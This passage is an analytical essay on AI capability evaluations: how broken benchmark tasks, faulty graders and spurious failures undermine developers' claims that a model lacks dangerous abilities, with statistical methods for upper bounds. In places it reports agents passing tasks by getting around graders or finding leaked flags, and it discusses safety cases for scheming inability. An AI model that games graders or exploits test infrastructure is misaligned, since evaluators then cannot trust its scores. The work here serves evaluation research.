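The most direct way to check a failed task is to show that something can pass it. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends writing a reference solution for every task to prove that the task is solvable and the graders work. It also warns that when a frontier model fails all of many attempts at a task, this is "most often a signal of a broken task, not an incapable agent". This is a problem for inability arguments because a developer would offer the same 0% pass rate as evidence that the model is incapable.

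Lue Chee Lip, Moraski and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?*, investigated such tasks on a large scale. They studied 639 tasks that contributors had proposed for the command-line benchmark Terminal-Bench 3 and that agents had attempted. No agent had honestly passed 125 of them. Lue Chee Lip and colleagues put each of these tasks into the first category that fitted:

| Finding | Tasks |
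|---|---|
| The reference solution fails | 14 |
| Infrastructure problems caused at least half of the failed attempts | 8 |
| A solver can pass only by getting around the grader | 4 |
| The reference solution passes every recorded run | 78 |
| Too little evidence to decide | 21 |

At least 26 of the 125 tasks (21%) were faulty. Even if all 21 undecided tasks were faulty, the total would be only 38%, so Anthropic's "most often" does not hold for this set. The share may be lower here because the contributors were trying to write tasks that agents could not do. But a developer who cited all 125 as evidence of inability would be wrong about at least a fifth of them.

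The pass rate doesn't show which failures are spurious. Two tasks both had a pass rate of 0%. On one, which had passed the checks, agents made 33 attempts, and a typical failed attempt produced about 275,000 tokens (word fragments) of output. On the other, all 18 attempts ended in infrastructure failures before the agent had done any real work.

A passing reference solution shows only that one solution worked at least once, not that the grader would accept a different correct solution. For 53 of the 78 cleared tasks, this evidence comes from a single run. The pylint task from SWE-bench Verified would pass this check despite its overly strict tests, because they accept the original programmer's fix.

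The evidence also goes out of date. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found faults in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, although its builders had reviewed the tasks carefully before release. In 12 of the 28, something outside the benchmark, such as a software package or a website, had changed since release. Evaluators can catch most such changes by rerunning the reference solutions shortly before they test a model.

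People working only from a task's instructions can find faults that a reference solution doesn't reveal, because whoever wrote the solution already knew what the grader accepts. Anthropic suggests asking whether two experts could each pass the task and would independently agree on what counts as passing. In *FDE-Bench*, a human participant solved a task that no agent in the main comparison had solved, which is good evidence that those failures were real. If people fail as well, the result is harder to interpret, because they may lack the skill.

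### Reading the run

A record of what the agent did can show why it failed. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) mainly reports pass rates when it tests models before release. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* argues that these rates need to be supported by such records, partly because agent tests depend on many pieces of software, any of which may have bugs.

*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) collects examples of scores that were too high or too low. In one example, a scoring bug understated Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance by 16% on HCAST, a set of tasks that METR uses to measure autonomous work.

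Kirgis and colleagues also examined runs from the airline part of τ-Bench, in which an agent serves simulated customers. They measured how often agents succeeded on all five attempts at a task, and found that errors and ambiguities in the tasks had caused this rate to be understated by nearly 50%. Such faults especially distort measures of consistency. If a faulty simulated customer ruins one attempt in ten, even a perfect agent will succeed on all five only 59% of the time.

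Reviewers catch more of these errors when they have complete records. When Dong and colleagues removed the screenshots from their 150 runs, one AI reviewer found eight grader errors instead of 14, and the other found six instead of 10.

Some failures are real but don't show whether a model has the skill the task is meant to test. In *Beyond End-to-End Success*, Shao, Fang and colleagues (2026) confirmed that a hacking task was solvable, then gave it to agents, which had to find a piece of information, carry out several other steps and then use the information. Gemini 2.5 Flash often failed, which looked like a memory problem, but in many runs it had never found the information. It found the information in 95.4% of runs when given a hint about how to tell the network services apart, compared with 65.5% when given an unhelpful message of the same length. After finding the information, it usually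 finished the task. The same hint made Gemini 3.7 Flash less likely to find the information, and many more of that model's failures came later in the task. Evaluators therefore have to diagnose failures again for each new model.

Whether such early failures support an inability claim depends on the risk model. If the AI system would have to attack alone, failing to find the information is a real limit. If a human attacker could supply it, the failure provides little evidence about whether the two could succeed together.

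Time limits can also cause spurious failures, because a real attacker may be able to wait longer. Buchanan and colleagues found that more than half of the failed runs on their repaired version of Terminal-Bench had run out of time.

### Automated audits and repairs

Reading every run takes a lot of work, so several teams have given the job to AI agents. Wang and colleagues, who spent about $0.60 per task, compared audits of eight benchmarks that used only the task's files with audits that also used records of agents' attempts. On average, only 53% of the major issues found with the records had also been rated major without them. Reading only the instructions and the grader's code therefore misses much of what goes wrong when a task runs.

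An AI auditor that sees failed runs might blame the task whenever the agent fails. Wang and colleagues tested for this and found that their auditor also reported major issues in many tasks that agents had passed.

Buchanan and colleagues used AI auditors to help repair Terminal-Bench 2.0. The auditors flagged 35 tasks, and the maintainers repaired 20 of them (57.1%). The maintainers also repaired eight faulty tasks that the auditors had missed, so the auditors caught 71.4% of the 28 repaired tasks. The auditors' true performance may be worse, because the audit helped to decide which tasks to repair.

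The team also tried its method on 34 tasks from another benchmark, which people then reviewed in full. Reviewers confirmed 12 of the 14 tasks the method had flagged. They also found three faults it had missed, as well as two bugs in shared grading code that affected 13 tasks. An audit that examines tasks one at a time can easily miss such shared faults.

When auditing the evidence for an inability claim, missing a fault is worse than wrongly flagging a task, because a missed fault leaves a spurious failure in the evidence, while a wrong flag wastes a reviewer's time. So it makes sense to let an automated audit flag too many tasks and have people check the flagged ones.

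The surest way to learn whether a model could have done a faulty task is to repair the task and run the model on it again. When Buchanan and colleagues retested 19 agents on Terminal-Bench 2.1, their repaired version of the benchmark, individual scores moved by up to 12 percentage points. Pass rates on five tasks rose from 15% or lower to above 50%, mostly because the new graders accepted valid solutions that the old ones had rejected.

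The weakest agents gained nothing from the repairs, and the two that had scored below 40% did slightly worse. Of the 28 repaired tasks, 19 were hard, so these agents would usually have failed them anyway. Some repairs also tightened grading that had given undeserved credit. This fits the arithmetic above, in which defects hide much more ability in strong models than in weak ones.

Evaluators have to check the repairs too. In one task, the grader required the agent to leave a database file unchanged, but the instructions didn't mention this. The team added the rule to the instructions. Dropping it from the grader would also have removed the mismatch, but it would have changed what the task tests.

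### Tasks beyond human skill

All these checks require someone who can recognise a correct solution. This is a growing problem because the inability claims developers still make in late 2026 increasingly concern expert-level or superhuman work. If no person can do a task, there may be no reference solution, and a reviewer who reads the run may not be able to tell whether the model's unfamiliar approach would have worked.

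Task authors can sometimes test a task without solving it from scratch, by working backwards. An author who plants a flaw in a large program knows where it is and can write an attack that uses it, even if very few people could have found it. Running that attack confirms that the environment and the grader work, but not that a solver starting from the instructions has enough information to find the flaw. This method doesn't work for open-ended research, such as designing something new, because the author has no known answer to work back from.

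When Lue Chee Lip and colleagues lacked the evidence to decide whether a failure was spurious or real, they put the task in a separate category and did not count it as hard. A safety case could do the same by reporting how many of the model's failures were on tasks that a reference solution or a person had passed, and how many were on tasks that nobody had shown to be solvable.

### What happens when evaluators check only the failures

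Most of these audits started from failures. That saves effort, because false negatives are found among the failures, but it biases the corrected score upwards. Suppose a model passes 60 of 100 tasks, five of them through leaked answers or weak graders, and five of its 40 failures are spurious. The two errors cancel out, so 60 is the right score. An evaluator who corrects only the failures will report 65.

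Medical researchers face the same problem when they evaluate diagnostic tests. *Estimates of sensitivity and specificity can be biased* (Ringham, Alonzo and colleagues, 2010) shows that accuracy estimates from screening trials can mislead when only people with a negative first result take a second test. One remedy is to report the extra checks separately. In *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel*, researchers investigated samples on which the new test disagreed with the standard method, but they did not use the findings to recalculate the new test's accuracy.

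Checking only failures is a flaw in a ranking, and a worse one if evaluators check only one model's failures. The *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard lists the top agent at 77.78%, with 95.5% in brackets after a manual check. The runner-up, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the same coding tool, has only an original score, 62.22%. The gap is about 16 points on the original scores and 33 if a reader uses the top agent's corrected score. Nobody has reported how many of the runner-up's 17 failures were spurious.

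Correcting spurious failures without also removing undeserved passes biases the score upward, but this is often acceptable in an inability claim. If the model's score stays below the threshold even after evaluators have counted every spurious failure as a pass, removing undeserved passes could only lower the score further and would not change the conclusion.

This reasoning needs a sound threshold. If the threshold comes from people who took the same test, weak graders may have given them undeserved passes, which would make it too high. A model could then fall below the threshold while matching those people's real ability. If the claim is that a new model is no more capable than an old one, evaluators also need to check both models' failures in the same way. Correcting only the old model's spurious failures would raise its score and make the new model look safer.

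Checking a sample of passes can reveal how many the model achieved without using the ability being tested. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) describes a task that asks for an efficient sorting network, a fixed series of comparisons that puts 16 inputs in order. The best known network uses 60 comparisons and is public. An agent reproduced it and got full marks, so its score reflected recall rather than the search the task was meant to test. If passes like this one push a model over a threshold, a developer who has checked them can show that the test overstated the model's ability.

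Checking the passes also helps in judging the failures. Evaluators may assume that a task is sound once any model has passed it, and so never look for defects in it. This is unsafe because the model may have passed by getting around the grader, which was the only way solvers could pass the four Terminal-Bench tasks. An evaluator who took such a pass at face value would treat every other model's failure on that task as real. An undeserved pass can still be a warning, because a model that breaks into the test infrastructure has shown a hacking skill, even if it isn't the skill the task was meant to measure.

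### Claims about 99% reliability

Defects matter most for claims about very high reliability. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes with a given probability, usually 50%. It warns that measuring this at 99% would take about 300 highly varied tasks for each range of task lengths. The tasks would also need label noise (the share of wrong results caused by broken or unfair tasks) far below 1%. Otherwise every model might level off at a score of 98%, and their estimated 99% time horizons would all be zero.

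A 1% defect rate is too high under the spurious-share formula. A model that is 99% reliable will fail about three of 300 sound tasks. If 1% of the tasks are unsolvable, they add about three more failures, so half of all failures are spurious. Keeping the spurious share below a tenth would require a defect rate of about 0.1%. Even one unsolvable task among the 300 would cause a quarter of the failures.

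Unsolvable test tasks affect any safety argument that a model is too unreliable to do harm, for example because it would have to act covertly through many steps without a mistake. If 2% of a test's tasks are unsolvable, a developer could keep reporting that its models fall short of 99% reliability long after they had passed it.

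## Why both errors harm a leaderboard but mainly one harms an inability claim

A test with unsolvable tasks may still rank models correctly, because they all face the same broken tasks. But those tasks can undermine an inability claim, which depends on how high a single model's score is.

### The argument in four premises

The general argument has four premises:

1. A leaderboard compares models, so an error in either direction can put a model in the wrong place.
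2. An inability claim says that a model's capability lies below a fixed level.
3. False positives raise the measured level, so a model that still measures below the threshold is, if anything, weaker than it looks.
4. False negatives lower the measured level, so a model can measure below the threshold when its capability is above it.

If all four hold, both errors threaten a leaderboard, but only false negatives threaten an inability claim. This version is reconstructed from ideas that several authors state separately. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) contrasts mainstream AI research, which shows what a system can do, with alignment research, which must show what nobody can make a system do.

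Barnett and Thiergart (2024) similarly argue, in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, that completing a task establishes a lower bound on a model's capability, but failing it does not establish an upper bound, because another method might have brought the ability out. On one hacking benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of the buffer overflow vulnerabilities, a common kind of memory error. With better tooling, it exploited 71% on a single attempt and all of them with several attempts.

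Those false negatives came from weak tooling, not from defective tasks. Evaluators can repair a task and confirm that it works, but they can never be sure that they have tried every prompt and tool. Barnett and Thiergart therefore conclude that tests of behaviour cannot set an upper bound on capability. Task defects alone would justify only the weaker conclusion that a bound is only as reliable as the tasks used to set it. Barnett and Thiergart do allow that tests could in principle rule out added misuse risk, if evaluators were better than attackers at drawing out dangerous abilities. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) is less absolute and describes current tests as "not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability".

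Barnett and Thiergart also describe a success as conclusive, which is too strong. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* reports that the grader of one benchmark, WildClawBench, gave full marks to an empty submission. A pass shows a lower bound on capability only if the task is sound.

Even so, a pass can be much stronger evidence than a failure. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates the difference for tests that look for harmful outputs. If a procedure has probability ε of reporting a problem that isn't there, a reproduced finding multiplies the odds of a real problem by 1/ε, or 20 when ε is 5%. A search for a rare event that finds nothing leaves the odds almost unchanged. Failures on a capability test can be stronger evidence than such a search, because a capable model should pass a sound task fairly often.

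### How defects change the observed pass rate

Let *p* be the share of tasks that a model could do if every task worked. As before, *s* is the test's sensitivity and *f* is its false pass rate. The letter *q* now stands for the observed pass rate, not for the chance of passing a defective task as it did earlier. Then

*q* = *s* *p* + *f* (1 − *p*).

The first term counts the tasks the model can do and the test records as successes. The second counts the tasks the model can't do but passes anyway. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, uses the same equation for AI models that grade other models' answers. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) calls it the classical misclassification relationship. Solving it for *p* gives a correction Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test.

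The asymmetry is easiest to see when a test makes only one kind of error. With no false negatives, *s* is 1 and *q* = *p* + *f*(1 − *p*), which is never less than *p*, so a model measured below the threshold is below it, apart from luck in a small sample. With no false positives, *f* is 0 and *q* = *s* *p*, which is never more than *p*, so a model measured below the threshold may be above it.

Most tests make both errors. Suppose that model A can do 80% of the tasks and model B can do 60%.

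| | Model A | Model B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks the model can do | 80% | 60% | A, by 20 points |
| Score with shared defects (*s* = 0.8, *f* = 0.1) | 66% | 52% | A, by 14 points |
| Score if the tests reject more of A's correct work (*s* = 0.7 for A and 0.95 for B, *f* = 0.1) | 58% | 61% | B, by 3 points |
| Score if B finds more shortcuts (*s* = 0.8, *f* = 0.1 for A and 0.5 for B) | 66% | 68% | B, by 2 points |

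When the two models share the same *s* and *f*, the gap between their scores is (*s* − *f*) times the true gap, here 0.7 × 20 = 14 points. The gap shrinks, but the models stay in the same order as long as *s* exceeds *f*.

Now suppose a developer claims that each model can do less than 70% of the tasks. This is true of B but false of A. With shared defects, the leaderboard still correctly ranks A first, but A's score of 66% seems to support the false claim. The same results can therefore be good enough for a ranking but misleading in a safety case.

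Either error can put the wrong model first when the defect behind it affects the models differently. In the third row, B might remember the function names that overly strict tests require, while A writes equally good code with different names. In the fourth, B might be better at finding leaked answers.

Graders do make errors at different rates on different models. In Fiedler's test on biology questions, one AI grader had an *s* − *f* of 0.53 on answers from Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.18 on answers from Gemma 3 12B. When one biology comparison was corrected on the assumption that the grader's error rates were the same for both models, the result favoured the wrong model with high confidence.

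A grader that looks accurate overall can also distort a comparison. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (Crayton, 2026) shows that the distortion equals the difference between the two sides' net errors. A side's net error is its false positives minus its false negatives, each as a share of all its results. Crayton compared how often models made unsupported claims after different prompts. The automatic scorer had an overall F1 score (a common measure of accuracy) of 0.916 out of 1, but its false positive rate ranged from 2.6% to 33.3% depending on the prompt. It measured a difference of 9.3 points between two of the prompts, while the AI rater that Crayton used as a reference measured 2.3 points, which could have been chance.

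### What corrections did to real rankings

On SWE-bench Verified, defects affected the scores more than the order at the top. When Wang and colleagues removed every task in which their AI auditor had found a major or minor issue, the scores of the top 15 agents in the new ranking rose by 10.7 to 13.2 points. The top three kept their places, though some agents lower down moved by up to eight places. When they removed only the tasks with major issues, scores rose by four or five points and most agents moved by no more than two places. Some of these gains may come from dropping tasks that were hard as well as faulty. But an inability claim with a threshold a few points above the original score could fail after such a correction, even if the ranking stayed much the same.

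Small changes in rank mean little anyway. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) calculated how much ranks on the same benchmark could vary by chance, given the limited number of tasks. The models tied for ninth and tenth place each had an 80% interval from fifth to 21st.

Corrections to BIRD, which tests whether agents can turn questions into database queries, changed the order much more. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (Jin, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports errors in 52.8% of the examples in one official subset. The researchers corrected a random sample of 100 questions from the larger development set and retested 16 agents. Agents moved by up to nine places in either direction, and one called CHESS rose from seventh place with 62% to first with 81%. The correlation between the old and new rankings was only 0.32, where 1 would mean no change. Some of this reshuffling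 must be chance, since there were only 100 questions. But the corrections lowered some agents' scores and raised others', so the errors had not affected all agents equally.

Older benchmarks that don't test agents have the same problem. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) reported that rankings of image classifiers changed significantly when researchers corrected wrong labels in ImageNet, a standard image-recognition benchmark, and scored the classifiers on the relabeled images.

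### When false positives can support a false inability claim

Four cases test whether false negatives are the only threat to an inability claim. Their reasoning follows from the equation, and the numbers are invented except where a source is named.

False positives can cancel false negatives in an average. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes this for an AI system that estimates how much content breaks a platform's rules. The errors balance at one true rate, and the system's estimate is too high below that rate and too low above it. For a test with *s* = 0.8 and *f* = 0.1, the errors balance for a model that can do a third of the tasks. The test overstates the ability of weaker models and understates that of stronger ones, which are the models an inability claim is most likely to be wrong about.

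A small net error can hide many individual ones. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), an AI judge made eight false positives and 16 false negatives, but these 24 errors changed the measured rate by only four percentage points.

*Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) shows how much the method of correction matters when both errors are common. ImageNet-Hard consists of images that an earlier AI model could not classify, and many of them have wrong labels. Guo first accepted the corrected labels as well as the original ones, which removes false negatives but leaves false positives. On the images that come from ImageNet, the best model's score rose from 62.5% to 70.5%. Guo then accepted only the corrected labels, on a slightly smaller set of images, and the score rose only from 64.3% to 65.3%. The rise was small because 26% of the answers previously marked wrong were now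 correct, but 13% of those previously marked correct were now wrong.

When false positives cancel false negatives, they raise the score and so make a false inability claim less likely to look true. Removing only the false positives takes away this protection. Suppose model A, which can do 80% of the tasks, takes a test with *s* = 0.8 and *f* = 0.5. It scores 74%, and the developer correctly concludes that it is above the 70% threshold. An engineer then repairs the weak graders until *f* is zero. Model A now scores 64%, and the developer wrongly concludes that it is below the threshold. A developer whose model has just crossed a threshold has a strong motive to make this repair and little motive to look for false negatives as well.

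Replacing easy tasks can have the same effect. When models pass most of a benchmark, its builders often keep only the tasks that models still fail. This removes tasks that models passed without the ability and keeps tasks that wrongly fail capable models. Guo measured the effect on ImageNet, where 11.1% of all labels are wrong. Of the images that all 66 classifiers in one group got wrong, 61% were mislabeled. A dangerous-capability test built this way could have a far higher proportion of defective tasks than the original set.

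#### A positive control that passes by a shortcut

Evaluators can check a test's sensitivity with a positive control, a model or person known to have the capability. If the control passes nearly every task, the test seems able to detect the capability, although the control may have passed some broken tasks by using a shortcut.

A test of 20 hacking tasks might include six in which the server is dead but the flag was mistakenly left in a file that anyone can open. A strong control model finds the file each time and scores 20 out of 20. The evaluator concludes that the test has a sensitivity of 100%, although it is 70% for a model that attacks the servers as intended. The next model never looks for the file, so it fails all six tasks, and the evaluator counts these failures as evidence of inability. The control's false positives kept the evaluator from noticing the dead servers, which then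 caused false negatives for the next model.

The broken challenge that o1-preview completed would have looked sound if OpenAI had been using that model as a control. Strong controls may be especially likely to mislead in this way. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* warns that a stronger agent can discover a shortcut that earlier agents did not use.

A control with advance information about what the grader accepts can mislead evaluators even without taking a shortcut, as can a reference solution. Wang and colleagues describe a Terminal-Bench 2 task whose reference solution passes because it uses an exact file path that isn't in the instructions. Evaluators should therefore give controls only the instructions and check how a control passed before counting the pass.

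#### Older scores that flatten a trend

Some safety arguments cover models that nobody has tested yet. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes such an argument in Google DeepMind's model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If a model stays below an "alert threshold", DeepMind assumes that models developed before the next regular tests will not reach the dangerous level either. This assumption holds only if capability does not rise too quickly between tests. Barnett and Thiergart doubt that anyone can guarantee this, because dangerous abilities may appear sooner than expected or without warning signs.

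False positives can make progress look slower than it is. Suppose three successive models can do 20%, 40% and 60% of the tasks, and the threshold is 80%. Suppose also that leaked answers inflated the older models' scores, and that the evaluators removed those answers before testing the newest model.

| | First model | Second model | Third model | Straight-line forecast for the fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
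| Tasks the model can do | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% |
| Measured score | 40% | 50% | 60% | 70% |

The newest score is correct, and so is the claim that the third model is below the threshold. But the developer expects the fourth model to fall ten points short, when on the true trend it would reach the threshold.

False passes can make a forecast too late only if the false pass rate falls over time. A constant rate also flattens the trend, but it raises every score, so the measured trend reaches the threshold no later than the true one. If newer models find more shortcuts, the measured trend is too steep and the forecast errs towards caution. Evaluators should therefore check old scores for false passes before using them in a forecast, even if nobody still needs an inability claim about the old models.

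#### A threshold based on another model's score

A developer may argue that a new model is safe because it is no more capable than one that people have already used without serious harm. The threshold is then the older model's score, so the claim compares models, as a leaderboard does, and the premise that the threshold is a fixed level no longer holds.

Suppose the older model can do 50% of the tasks and passes 30% of the rest through leaked answers, so it scores 65%. The new model can do 60% and finds no leaks, so it scores 60%. False positives alone have made the stronger model look weaker.

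With a relative threshold, even many false negatives do no harm if the same defects affect both models equally, because the models' order doesn't change. This is a good reason to test both models on the same tasks with the same tools. But doing so doesn't show that the defects affect both equally, and the older model's record may reflect its safeguards or luck more than a lack of ability.

#### How far to qualify the claim

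False negatives are the main threat to an inability claim, but false positives can harm one too. False positives in a model's own score cannot make it look less capable than it is. But this protects an inability claim only if the threshold is fixed independently and nobody has removed the false positives while leaving the false negatives. False positives can also do harm in the results of a positive control, an older model or a reference model, because evaluators use those results to interpret the tested model's score. Evaluators need to check those results for both errors.

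How much a false negative matters also depends on what else the safety case contains. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) examines a case that adds oversight and other safeguards to an inability argument inherited from Google DeepMind. It concludes that many of the doubts would defeat an inability argument on its own but matter less there, because much of the case rests on the safeguards. A false negative in such a case removes one layer of protection but leaves others in place.

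### What false positives cost

A false positive can do harm even when it leaves an inability claim intact. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) describe the usual procedure, in which a developer whose model can do the proxy tasks takes some action, such as withholding the model or stopping its training until the risk has been dealt with. They warn that false negatives can lead evaluators to believe wrongly that a system is incapable. They don't discuss false positives, but under the same procedure, if a model passed because the answers had leaked, the developer would withhold it or stop its training unnecessarily.

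Needless restrictions also affect users. If leaked flags push a model over a hacking threshold, the developer may add filters that refuse to help a network administrator test her own systems, even though the model could not have helped a serious attacker. Designers of safety filters already count such interference as a drawback. *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (2026) reports how often its system flags harmless cases as well as how often it misses risky ones, and treats fewer unnecessary interventions as an improvement. Those errors come from a filter rather than a capability test, but they harm users in a similar way.

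A false alarm also delays release while evaluators read the runs, repair the tasks and test the model again. The delay can hold back useful work, including research on defences, and it favours competitors who check less carefully. But the developer can usually release the model later, whereas nobody can recall published weights after discovering that the failures that made the model look safe were spurious.

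False positives are probably easier to discover, too. A developer who wants to release a model has good reason to investigate a pass that blocks the release, and much less reason to investigate a failure that allows it. This should limit the harm from false positives, but it also makes false negatives more likely to remain in the evidence.

Frequent false alarms can eventually cause the more dangerous error. Suppose a developer runs 50 tests of different dangerous capabilities, and its model is truly above the threshold on two of them. If each of the other 48 tests has a 10% chance of a false alarm, the developer can expect about five false alarms and at most two real ones. Staff who investigate will find that most alarms come from leaked answers or weak graders, and after a few releases they may assume this without looking. They could then dismiss a real crossing as another faulty test,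 with the same result as a false negative. One safeguard is to require anyone who wants to dismiss an alarm to first show how the model passed those tasks without the capability.

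## From a defect rate to an upper bound on capability

An inability claim is a claim that a model's capability lies below some level, and a raw score alone can't establish this. A model that fails both tasks of a two-task test scores 0%, as does one that fails all 200 tasks of a larger test. But a model able to do 70% of such tasks would fail two in a row about one time in 11, and would practically never fail 200 in a row. The developer therefore needs an upper bound, the highest success rate still compatible with the results at a stated level of confidence. At 95% confidence, the upper bound is 78% if the model fails two tasks out of two, and 1.5% if it fails 200 out of 200.

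Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* defines a capability evaluation as one that produces an upper bound on the model's score on some measure of risk. A statistical bound allows for luck in the choice of tasks and, with extra work, for defects in them. But it applies only to the model with the prompts and tools that the evaluators used, so it does not address Barnett and Thiergart's objection that better prompts or tools may bring out more ability.

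### Which hypothesis the test should reject

A statistical test starts from a hypothesis and rejects it if the results would be too improbable were it true. For an inability claim, the starting hypothesis should be that the model reaches the threshold.

Suppose a developer has to show that a model can do fewer than 15% of hacking tasks of a certain kind, and the model fails all five tasks in a small test. If the developer starts by assuming that the model is below the threshold, five failures give no reason to doubt that assumption, and a smaller test would be even less likely to raise doubt. If the developer starts by assuming that the model can do 15% of the tasks, the probability of five failures is 0.85⁵, or 44%. A model at the threshold would often fail all five tasks, so the failures don't support the developer's claim.

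Veterinary scientists face the same problem when they declare a region free of a disease without testing every animal. Heisey, Jennelle and colleagues (2014) studied chronic wasting disease, a fatal brain disease of deer, in *Using Auxiliary Information to Improve Wildlife Disease Surveillance*. Their starting hypothesis is that the share of infected animals is at or above a target level. A conventional test controls only the risk of wrongly rejecting its starting hypothesis, so they choose the hypothesis whose wrongful rejection would do more harm. This also puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to declare the region disease-free. Meletis, Conrady and colleagues (2024) set up the problem the same way for cattle diseases in a review of ways to show that a herd or country is free of an infection.

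Under this hypothesis, a positive result does not mean the opposite of a negative one. *Coordinated surveillance system under the One Health approach for cross‐border pathogens* explains that if every animal in a large enough sample tests negative, the infection rate is probably below the target, but a single positive does not show that the rate is above it. Likewise, if a model passes one of 20 tasks, the upper bound on its pass rate is 21.6%, so the claim that it cannot reach 15% is unproved but not refuted.

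*When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, ICML 2026) applies this reasoning to AI models. It examines when an evaluator can conclude, from the number of successes in a given number of independent trials, that a model's true success rate is below a safety threshold. The test is one-sided because only a rate at or above the threshold would make that conclusion false.

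They also offer a sequential version, which needs up to 40% fewer trials on average when the capability is absent. It uses the sequential probability ratio test, in which the evaluator weighs the evidence after every trial and stops once it is strong enough. For example, the evaluator might compare the 15% threshold with a rate of 2%. A failure is 0.98/0.85 = 1.15 times as probable at 2% as at 15%, and a pass is only 0.02/0.15 = 0.13 times as probable. The evaluator multiplies the ratios from all trials so far and declares the model below the threshold if the product reaches 20, which keeps the risk of wrongly clearing a model at the threshold to 5%. If the model fails every task, the test ends after 22 trials, whereas a fixed-length test that allows one pass needs 30.

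Task defects are especially problematic for a sequential test because each broken task counts as a failure and moves the test closer to its stopping point. If 30% of the tasks are broken, the evaluator will still stop after 22 straight failures, but only about 15 of them will carry any information.

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their methods to published results and found that several widely cited reports of a missing capability were statistically underpowered at the thresholds implied by their policy claims. An underpowered test has little chance of supporting a claim even when the claim is true. For example, a model has to fail 59 tasks in a row to support a claim at a 5% threshold, so a 20-task test can't support it even if the model fails every task. Developers who test for several capabilities need more tasks for each one. The Bonferroni correction, one of the corrections Bukkapatnam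 and Karuturi derive, divides the allowed error among the tests. With five capabilities, each test gets 1% instead of 5%, and a 15% threshold requires 29 straight failures instead of 19.

All these counts assume that every task works.

### The exact bound and the rule of three

The usual way to calculate an upper bound from a small number of passes and failures is the Clopper-Pearson method, also called the exact binomial method. It finds the success rate at which a result as low as the observed one, or lower, would occur just 5% of the time. When a model passes none of *n* independent tasks, the calculation is short. A model with success rate *p* fails all *n* with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives

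upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

The rule of three approximates this formula as 3/*n*, which works well for large tests. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* gives the exact bound for zero harmful outputs in 520 prompts as 0.57%, and the shortcut gives 0.58%. For 20 tasks, however, the exact bound is 13.9% and the shortcut gives 15%, so a developer with a 15% threshold needs the exact formula.

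The developer also needs to check which bound the software reports. Many programs print a two-sided 95% interval, which allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end. For zero passes in 20, the top of that interval is 16.8%, which is above the threshold. The one-sided bound of 13.9% is appropriate here because only an upper limit is needed, but the evaluator should choose the type of bound before seeing the results.

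The most common error bars are useless for a test that a model fails completely. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) explain in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that the standard formula estimates the standard error as √(*q*(1 − *q*)/*n*), where *q* is the observed pass rate and *n* is the number of test items. When *q* is zero, the error bar has zero width, as if there were no uncertainty.

Bowyer and colleagues consider the Clopper-Pearson interval wider than necessary and recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one instead. For zero passes in 20, the one-sided Wilson bound is 11.9%, and the Bayesian bound that treats all success rates as equally likely beforehand is 13.3%. Heisey and colleagues take Clopper-Pearson as their standard because its error rate never exceeds the stated one. They found a case in which a different Bayesian method with a nominal confidence of 95% achieved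 only 87%.

For an inability claim, the more conservative Clopper-Pearson bound makes sense. Suppose the claim is that a model's pass rate is below 15%, and the model passes none of 16 working tasks. The Wilson upper bound is 14.5%, which supports the claim, while the Clopper-Pearson bound is 17.1%, which does not. A model with a true pass rate of exactly 15% would fail all 16 tasks 7.4% of the time, so the Wilson method would wrongly clear it more often than the intended 5%.

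### What six broken tasks do to a 20-task test

The opening example of a 20-task hacking test, six of whose tasks turn out to be impossible, can now be worked through against the 15% threshold. Assume that the tasks are a random sample of the kind of hacking in question. The model fails all 20, and at first everyone believes that all the tasks work:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) = 13.9%.

The developer concludes that the model is below the threshold. Then an engineer finds the six impossible tasks. Removing them leaves zero passes in 14:

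upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/14) = 19.3%.

The claim no longer stands, although the model scores 0% in both cases. A model exactly at the threshold would fail every task only 3.9% of the time if 20 tasks work, but 10.3% of the time if only 14 do.

Even two broken tasks would have undone the original claim, because the bound is 14.6% with 19 working tasks and 15.3% with 18. The developer can restore the claim by adding five working tasks or repairing five of the broken ones, if the model fails those too.

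Sometimes an evaluator knows how often tasks break but not which ones broke. Suppose each trial has a 30% chance of being spoiled, independently of the others, and a spoiled trial always ends in failure. A model that can do a share *p* of the tasks then passes only 0.7*p* of them. The 20 failures still limit the observed pass rate to 13.9%, so 0.7*p* can be at most 13.9%, and

upper bound = 13.9% / 0.7 = 19.9%.

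This is slightly higher than 19.3% because the number of working tasks is now uncertain. It might have been 14, 11 or 17, and having three fewer working tasks weakens the evidence more than having three more strengthens it. The result also assumes that the faults are independent, since a network failure that spoiled every trial at once would leave no evidence.

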